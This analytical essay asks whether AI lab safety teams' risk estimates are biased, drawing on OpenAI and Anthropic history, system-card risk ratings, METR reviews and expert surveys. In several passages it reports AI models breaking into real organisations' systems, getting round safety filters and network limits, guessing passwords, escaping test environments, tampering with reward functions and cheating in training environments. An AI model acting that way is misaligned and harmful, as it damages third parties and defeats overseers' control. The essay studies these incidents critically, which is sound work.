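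The reply about pay was stronger for the small nonprofits of that time than it is for the labs today. Safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI receive company stock like their colleagues, so few of them are making a financial sacrifice. But many of them have the skills to move to a job training models at the same company and keep their stock. A researcher whose safety team shrinks therefore loses a project she cares about, but probably not her income. The team's leader has more to lose, and is also the person most likely to brief management on the risk. The objection that the story fits everyone is a good answer to people who treat a motive as proof, but it doesn't show that the motive is absent.

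### What warnings and incidents have brought

OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests that warnings do not reliably bring resources, even when a lab promises them. When OpenAI created the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, it said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

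In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving that share, and that management had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Staff did not know whether the 20% would arrive in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. The promise also covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, the full amount would be 2% of the later total. By comparison, Anthropic reported using about 6% of its research computing for safety work.

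Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other that May. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. The team may have lost support for reasons other than its warnings, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman the previous November and lost most of his influence when Altman returned. Either way, an alarming forecast from the company's most famous scientist had led OpenAI to make a promise that it reportedly didn't keep.

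OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it broke up a small Mission Alignment team that had explained the company's purpose to staff and the public. Safety work didn't necessarily shrink, since OpenAI moved many of the people elsewhere. In December 2025 it also advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity, to lead its work on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

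Anthropic made its largest known transfer of staff before its best-known incidents, not in response to them. It described the transfer on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of the effort to early April. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was a tempting target for well-funded attackers, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale existing controls could not handle. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of model training and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

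In this case, an internal estimate brought resources without a public disaster. But the estimate concerned a familiar business risk, theft of the model, which would hurt shareholders as much as anyone. The engineers went to security rather than alignment research.

In April, Anthropic's alignment staff also got a freeze of roughly a month on changes to environments, the simulated tasks used in training its models. Staff had been building environments faster than the company could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company also rebuilt its review process and required every fixed environment to pass a new check. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. When the July incidents came to light, Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

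In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

| Date | What prompted the action | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's forecast of superintelligence | Promised a fifth of existing computing power, and reportedly delivered much less |
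| April 2026 | Anthropic's finding that its defences and checks had fallen behind | Moved about 150 engineers and froze training environments for a month |
| July and August 2026 | Break-ins by both companies' models | Paused some testing and training |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved the release |

Companies responded to a forecast about future systems with a promise, and to faults in existing systems with engineers, pauses and a cancelled launch. These are a few cases from two companies, and OpenAI's tests came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when managers were presumably more willing to listen. If the pattern holds, though, a high p(doom) does little to increase a safety team's budget. A team that wanted more resources would do better to exaggerate a fault in the current model, but other engineers can check whether a fault is real.

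The same pattern puts successful safety teams at a disadvantage, because a team that prevents every accident has none to point to. Anthropic's staff tried to get around this by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that monitoring or earlier reviews had found open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

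Anthropic thinks its spring spending on checks is a major reason its released models are unlikely to act recklessly. The experiment supports part of that claim, because it suggests that learning to cheat in training can make a model reckless. But the staff trained the model on a high concentration of bad environments, so the result doesn't show how much worse the released models would have been without the extra checks. The people who ran the experiment also work for the company that paid for the checks, and an exciting result helps justify more spending.

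### How a model gets its rating

Safety staff also write the documents that clear a model for release, and there most of the pressure is to understate risk. A high risk rating can delay a product, annoy the managers who allocate computing power and lower the value of the writers' shares. It can also reflect badly on the writers, because the rating covers safeguards and alignment training that they or their colleagues built. A safety team therefore has reason to make future models sound dangerous and the current one sound safe. Hubinger's worry about the coming decade and his calm about today's models fit this pattern, though he may be sincere about both.

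Safety staff don't usually make the final decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and staff check each new model against them. For Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, which came out in the spring.

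Anthropic staff rated Opus 5's risk as very low mostly by comparing it with Fable 5, then the company's strongest model on general sale. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and looked no worse behaved. Fable 5's own very low rating built on an analysis of Mythos Preview. This is a sensible way to handle frequent releases, but any error in the first analysis carries over to the rating of every later model.

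The staff also had new evidence from monitoring the company's own use of Opus 5. They caught it trying to get around safety filters or network limits and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. In one case, an early version lost its login and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, though ten million outputs could still include nearly a thousand of them. Anthropic did not regard them as a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish a user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own.

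Six days after publishing this rating, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. It had started investigating earlier in July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so some staff may already have been looking when the system card came out. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic's staff changed the rating to "low rather than very low" because the disclosures had left them less certain. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" three weeks later.

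Opus 5.5 has a worse risk rating than Opus 5, even though it got the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. The most likely explanation is that staff now trust good test scores less. The change came two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which counts against the idea that safety teams simply write what management wants. But a "low" rating still allowed the company to release the model, and "very low" would have been hard to defend after public break-ins.

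The system card is also franker than the advertising. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists safety among the model's improvements and leads with the audit scores. In the system card's opening summary, staff also report that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models they compared when tested as a coding and computer agent without the public version's extra safeguards. A team trying to please the sales department would have put that result much further back. But staff attach no probability to "low" or "very low", so later events can hardly contradict either.

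### Sixteen employees and a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that can do AI research, because such AI could make capabilities grow faster than people can manage. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up progress. For the second condition, staff look at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace.

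Anthropic staff once used a fixed set of tasks to check whether a model could replace a researcher, since a model that failed them clearly couldn't. Opus 5 beat the top human benchmark on all but two of the tasks, so they no longer rule out much. The most important evidence is now the staff's own experience that Opus 5 is not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. They may be right, but few researchers would want to conclude that a model could replace them. Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its research, but publishes only some of the results, for competitive reasons.

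For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It shared the questions with METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how the survey worked. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Anthropic still used the answers to support a claim that the risk was very low.

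Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It called Anthropic's summary inaccurate, since only 15 of the 16 were below 50%, and expected the company to correct it.

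METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic went back only to people who gave alarming answers, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have given a higher answer after a conversation, the follow-up could not have caught it. METR added that people may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form. The form wasn't neutral either. On it, Anthropic told respondents that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher safety level with stricter requirements, and introduced the key question with a line about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

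The sample was also small. If one in ten employees had thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and adding an option such as "<1% chance".

Staff could also have overestimated the risk. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. People who overrate a tool's help might also overrate its chance of replacing a colleague. METR cites the trial as a reason to distrust such surveys generally, so the trial doesn't show whether Anthropic's 16 staff were wrong, or in which direction.

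Anthropic surveyed employees again in April 2026, asking 18 of them about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months of further work on its tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but it did not hold one this time. The share of worrying first answers was similar in the two surveys. Anthropic published a result of zero for the first and the raw answers for the second, so most of the difference between the published results comes from the follow-up.

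In a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic said it was writing such reports partly to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" judgments about the research threshold. It still had to make that judgment for its broader risk report the same month. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

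### Where outside evaluators judged the same model

Outside evaluators are the closest thing to a comparison group for safety teams, because they study the same models but don't own shares in the company. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk claims and agreed with the main conclusion each time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Opus 4 and 4.1. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a February version of the sabotage report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. METR (2026) reviewed a later version in March, and METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's research-automation claim in May.

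| Anthropic's claim | METR's review | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | October 2025 | Agreed |
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | March 2026 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | May 2026 | Agreed, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate |

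METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's claim about automated research if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, and because people had used the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic's staff could not have known about those months of use when they cleared the model in February. By METR's standard, their estimate was about right, but they claimed more confidence than their evidence supported. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, for example if models did all the coding and experiments while people chose the direction.

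An absence of reported incidents is also weaker evidence than it seemed that spring. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest break-ins to April. Anthropic found them in July, and only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. METR published its review of the sabotage claim before any of these break-ins, but it too had drawn confidence from weeks of use without a major incident.

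METR faces pressure too. It reviewed the research-automation claim under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR published its criticisms, so the veto doesn't seem to have softened the review much. METR still depends on the company for access to unpublished material. It wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

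In September, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic said the outside results on AI research ability were consistent with its own. That is the company's summary, but testing before release at least lets outsiders object while the company can still delay the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran hacking tests on Opus 5. Anthropic cited them alongside its own when it judged the model stronger than Opus 4.8 and weaker than Mythos 5. The institute's findings on behaviour were less favourable to Anthropic. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, so customers would not have met the same conditions.

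The report did not refute Anthropic's rating of "very low", because unauthorised actions in a test fall far short of catastrophe. But Anthropic's preliminary investigation of its own three incidents found two alignment failures. The models seem to have explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both tendencies in previous system cards, most recently the one for Opus 5. Its safety staff had therefore documented both problems by the time they rated that model's risk as very low.

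## What surveys show when groups are compared

If commercial interest biases risk estimates, people who build AI for companies should give lower figures than academics, and safety researchers should give higher ones. Surveys can test both predictions by asking people in different jobs the same question. So far, the answers differ little between industry and academia but a lot between safety researchers and everyone else. Neither result is strong evidence about the labs, because few respondents work at one and people already worried about AI tend to choose safety work.

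### Industry and academic researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, put nearly identical questions to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%.

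AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's method, reports that industry and academic respondents both gave median estimates of at least 5%. Industry researchers usually have more to lose from alarm about AI than academics do. If that interest strongly lowered their estimates, the industry median should have been nearer 1% or 2%.

Medians can hide large differences between academics and company researchers, though, because people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 49 of 100 academics answer 20%, 5 answer 5% and 46 answer 1%, while 20 of 100 company researchers answer 20%, 35 answer 5% and 45 answer 1%. Both groups have a median of 5%, but the academics' mean is 10.5% and the company researchers' is 6.2%.

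Round numbers probably also explain much of the best-known change in the series. The median rose from 5% to 10% in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024 the share was 51%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. When that share passes half, the median jumps to 10%, even if hardly anyone has changed their mind.

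For the 2024 round, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio gives risk figures only for all respondents combined. A separate industry figure would reveal little about the labs anyway, because the team thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which have published less at these venues in recent years. In a survey like this, "industry" covers anyone at a company who publishes AI research, and most of them presumably own no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. Academics aren't entirely disinterested either, since the labs hire many of them.

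The 2024 answers also suggest that someone can oppose a slowdown, or defend capabilities research, without playing down the risk. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If similar people answered this question and the one about risk, at least one in six put the risk at 10% or more without preferring a slower pace.

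Some critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer, which would inflate every group's figures. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. AI Impacts replies that its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question about extinction, the median estimate would still have been 5%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest.

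These checks are good evidence that committed safety campaigners did not produce the 5%. They are weaker evidence about the 85% who never replied. AI Impacts found that women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often but gave higher risk estimates, so the two biases partly cancel. The project has a stake in the subject because it has ties to the AI safety community and depends on funders who care about it. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. The project's published reanalysis of the 2023 survey is a better safeguard, because its code is open source and sceptics can check the calculations.

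### Safety researchers and everyone else

Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* compared people by job more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57.

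Self-interest would predict this order, in which the people who work on the danger are least inclined to call it exaggerated and the people in companies are most inclined to. But the groups were small. All nine averages for the safety researchers are whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7), as they would be if seven people gave whole-number ratings. The industry averages fit 14 people, and the academic averages fit 55. The career percentages support these counts. Field reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers and 16.3% worked in industry, which would be 8 and 14 people out of 86. The percentages can't be out of all 111 participants, because no whole number of people is 9.3% of 111. Presumably 25 participants did not state a career, and one safety researcher did not rate the statements.

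With groups this small, chance alone can produce a gap. The standard error of a gap between two averages measures how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the survey with new people from the same groups. It is roughly

SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The standard deviation for this statement was 1.19 across the whole sample. For industry against academics, the standard error is

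1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) = 0.36.

| Groups compared | Gap in average rating | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and academics | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Academics and safety researchers | 1.70 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Industry and safety researchers | 2.00 | 0.55 | 3.6 |

The gap between industry respondents and academics is less than one standard error, and statisticians usually treat a gap of less than about two as too small to distinguish from chance. If a single industry respondent had answered 1 instead of 5, the industry average would have been 3.29, almost the same as the academics'. A survey would need about 125 people in each group to detect a true gap of 0.30.

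The safety researchers' gap is too large to attribute to chance. The calculation is rough for a group of seven, but it is probably conservative because it uses the standard deviation of the whole sample, which includes differences between groups as well as within them.

A standard error doesn't correct for selection bias. Most of the seven safety researchers were fellows of a single programme, ERA:AI in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. These fellows weren't on a lab's safety team, so they presumably had no lab budget to defend. Their answers are better evidence about who enters the field than about how working at a lab affects people's estimates.

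The industry respondents' answers didn't always match their supposed interests. They disagreed more strongly than the other groups that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", with an average of 1.86 against 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. These gaps are also small enough to be due to chance.

Field instead suggests that the disagreement arises because many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people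 who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary of AI safety.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary magazine article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result gives little support to the idea that the two sides would agree if the sceptics read the arguments.

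Leaders of the safety community give much higher risk estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security, all of whom agreed to share their answers, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%. The published AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 18% for a similar outcome with no deadline.

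Selection alone could produce a gap that large. According to Portfolio, 26% of respondents in the 2024 survey put the risk at 25% or more. If half of the safety community came from that group, its median estimate on joining would be about 25%, even if no one changed their estimate to suit a job. The true share is unknown, and some of the leaders may have become more worried since they joined.

### How wording moves the answers

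The summit survey and the AI Impacts survey also differ in wording and date, so comparing them is risky. Grace and colleagues measured the effect of wording by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. Within that single survey, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version. If two groups answer different questions, a gap of about ten percentage points in that share could therefore come entirely from the wording.

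Answers about timing are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The 50% date for all tasks also depended on the format. It was 34 years away among people who estimated the probability for given years, and 17 years away among people who estimated the year for given probabilities.

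A lab's staff could seem to expect powerful AI twice as soon as outsiders do merely because the two groups answered questions in different formats.

People also answer very differently when the question doesn't mention existential risk. In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named it as their main concern when asked an open question. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about other problems. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own competing survey, puts the response rate of what appears to be the same survey at 4%.

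Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 authors of AI papers and preprints in the first nine days of October 2026, a month after Coxon's resignation. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, and that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. From this one sample, an advocate of caution could quote the nearly two-thirds who find a major risk plausible, and a sceptic could quote the majority who put the chance of catastrophe below 10%.

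The sample is too small for fine comparisons, because a share of four in ten among 103 people is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The share giving 10% or more was no higher than in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, so the break-ins and public warnings of summer 2026 may not have made ordinary AI researchers more alarmed about catastrophe. This evidence is weak because the two surveys used different wording and different samples.

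### Safety staff at labs and at nonprofits

A better test of whether lab safety staff inflate the risk would compare them with people who do similar work elsewhere. A small survey that Rob Bensinger, who worked at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran in May 2021 allows a rough comparison. He contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. One of his two questions was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

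| Employer named by respondent | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other employer, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI alone | Some of the 22 | 21% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

The OpenAI respondents gave a lower average risk estimate than their peers elsewhere, and a far lower one than MIRI's staff. If OpenAI's safety staff had exaggerated to get a bigger budget, their estimates should have been higher than those of comparable people outside, unless the outsiders exaggerated even more. MIRI's staff may have had a motive to exaggerate, because a nonprofit that warns of extinction depends on donors who believe the warning. But someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of disaster is unlikely to want a job at OpenAI, so the difference may have existed before anyone was hired.

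The same OpenAI staff appear much more worried than AI researchers in general. Their median estimate was 26%, compared with the 5% that AI Impacts found, though Bensinger's survey asked about a broader outcome than extinction or disempowerment.

The sample is too small to support a stronger conclusion. The 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI came from four organisations, so OpenAI's average is probably based on fewer than ten people. Nobody named DeepMind. OpenAI's staff also had less at stake than they do now, because the survey took place eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The five people from MIRI raised the average for the whole sample from about 35% to 40%.

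The 17 respondents who did not name their employer gave higher estimates than most of those who did. People may be more willing to admit fear when nobody can link it to their company, which would be a sign of strategic reporting. But some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If five of them did, and gave estimates similar to those of the other MIRI respondents, the remaining 12 would average about 30%, close to everyone else.

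Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved technical safety problems. On a similar question in his survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He published his failed prediction with the result, and acknowledged that respondents might have given higher figures because they knew he was worried himself.

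Another anonymous survey from around the same time had 75 respondents from much the same community, and most people in both samples shared a set of ideas. Its median estimate was 10%, against 30% in Bensinger's survey. Respondents estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by any route, including deliberate misuse. That is a broader event than the one in Bensinger's question, so the estimates should have been higher. Only 1 of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, against 5 of 27 in Bensinger's sample. Respondents also chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made a low answer seem normal.

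Some estimates far higher than those of OpenAI's staff come from people with no obvious stake in either direction. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The most pessimistic were three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, who put it at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The three may well have influenced each other, and others in the survey thought the risk was low or said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. Still, their answers show that high estimates don't come only from people who depend on safety funding.

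Even panels of specialists in AI risk include few people from the labs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The study had 272 participants, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company and 102 at a university. A difference between the nine and the rest would be about as hard to interpret as the industry gap in Field's survey.

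Executives appear in this kind of research mostly as a point of comparison. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts for forecasts, and Portfolio reports that its median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. This gap could reflect lab leaders' interest in making the technology sound powerful, but it could also reflect their access to unreleased models, which most of the panel lacks. Expecting faster progress also isn't the same as expecting a higher risk of catastrophe.

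None of these surveys compares capabilities researchers with safety staff at the same lab, and the two Anthropic staff surveys did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. A lab with thousands of employees could easily find 125 people in each role to survey. An outside organisation would need to collect the answers, because staff might not trust their employer to keep them anonymous. The survey would also need separate questions about the arrival of superintelligence and its danger.

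A recent set of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that largely agrees with Coxon, is much less systematic. Palisade filmed 22 conversations with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published 12. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half. Palisade says the sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her answers because a lab pays her.

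## What each group at Anthropic said in autumn 2026

Within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over catastrophic risk, two of its safety leads answered him in public, its chief executive called for slower development, and the company described the same danger to investors. These people shared an employer and much of the same evidence, so differences between their statements are more likely to come from role or audience than differences between the statements of strangers in a survey. But people who train models see different internal results from people who test them. Those who spoke were also a self-selected handful from a staff of about 5,300.

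### A resignation and two replies

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post to Monday, 7 September, while *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates it to the next day.

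Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful. He considered the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure on it, but Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to develop such systems.

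His job should have given him reasons to play down the danger. Resigning removed some of those reasons and probably cost him unvested stock, since Nolan reported that week that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October. Money is a poor explanation for his post, though someone who has just given up a job also has a motive to believe that the cause deserved it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day or two. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He regards the company's present models as low risk and is concerned about future systems.

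Hubinger's incentives are less clear than his job title suggests. A manager who wants more researchers has a reason to report that the problem is unsolved. But solving it is his own department's job, and a manager protecting his reputation would have mentioned some progress. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to a result from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI with consequences as severe as extinction. The comparison is misleading because the survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years.

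Hubinger's reply opened with "Jacob is correct here", and headlines treated it as support for Coxon in general. Hubinger endorsed the claim that people at Anthropic sincerely fear extinction, but not the charge of irresponsibility. His remark that the company was trying its best suggests he disagreed with that charge. He also wrote "we", but he can't speak for everyone that includes, such as his colleague Jeremy Hadfield, who had sounded less worried in July.

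Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which tries to check what a model is doing internally as well as whether its answers look right. He posted a thread, saying he was speaking personally and not for the company. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. According to Nolan, he said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

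As evidence for his worry, Marks also wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour, and that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Readers can check the hacking for themselves, but they have to take his word for what senior colleagues think.

### Amodei's essay and his 25%

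Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, within a week of the resignation. He urged the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his central claim that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

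That sentence contains no probability, and a great reduction could mean cutting a risk from 20% to 5% or from 2% to 0.5%. The latest figure is the 25% that Amodei gave at an Axios event in September 2025. In a 2023 podcast interview, he had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, including through people misusing the technology and states fighting over it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a narrower outcome than the one he described.

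The 2025 figure is at the top of the 2023 range, so Amodei did not sound calmer as his company became more valuable. The figure doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger, because it covers more than extinction and has no deadline. If extinction within ten years made up two-fifths of the probability he gives to disaster, his answer to Hubinger's question would be 10%. If it made up one-fifth, his answer would be 5%, less than half of Hubinger's. His public statements are consistent with both shares.

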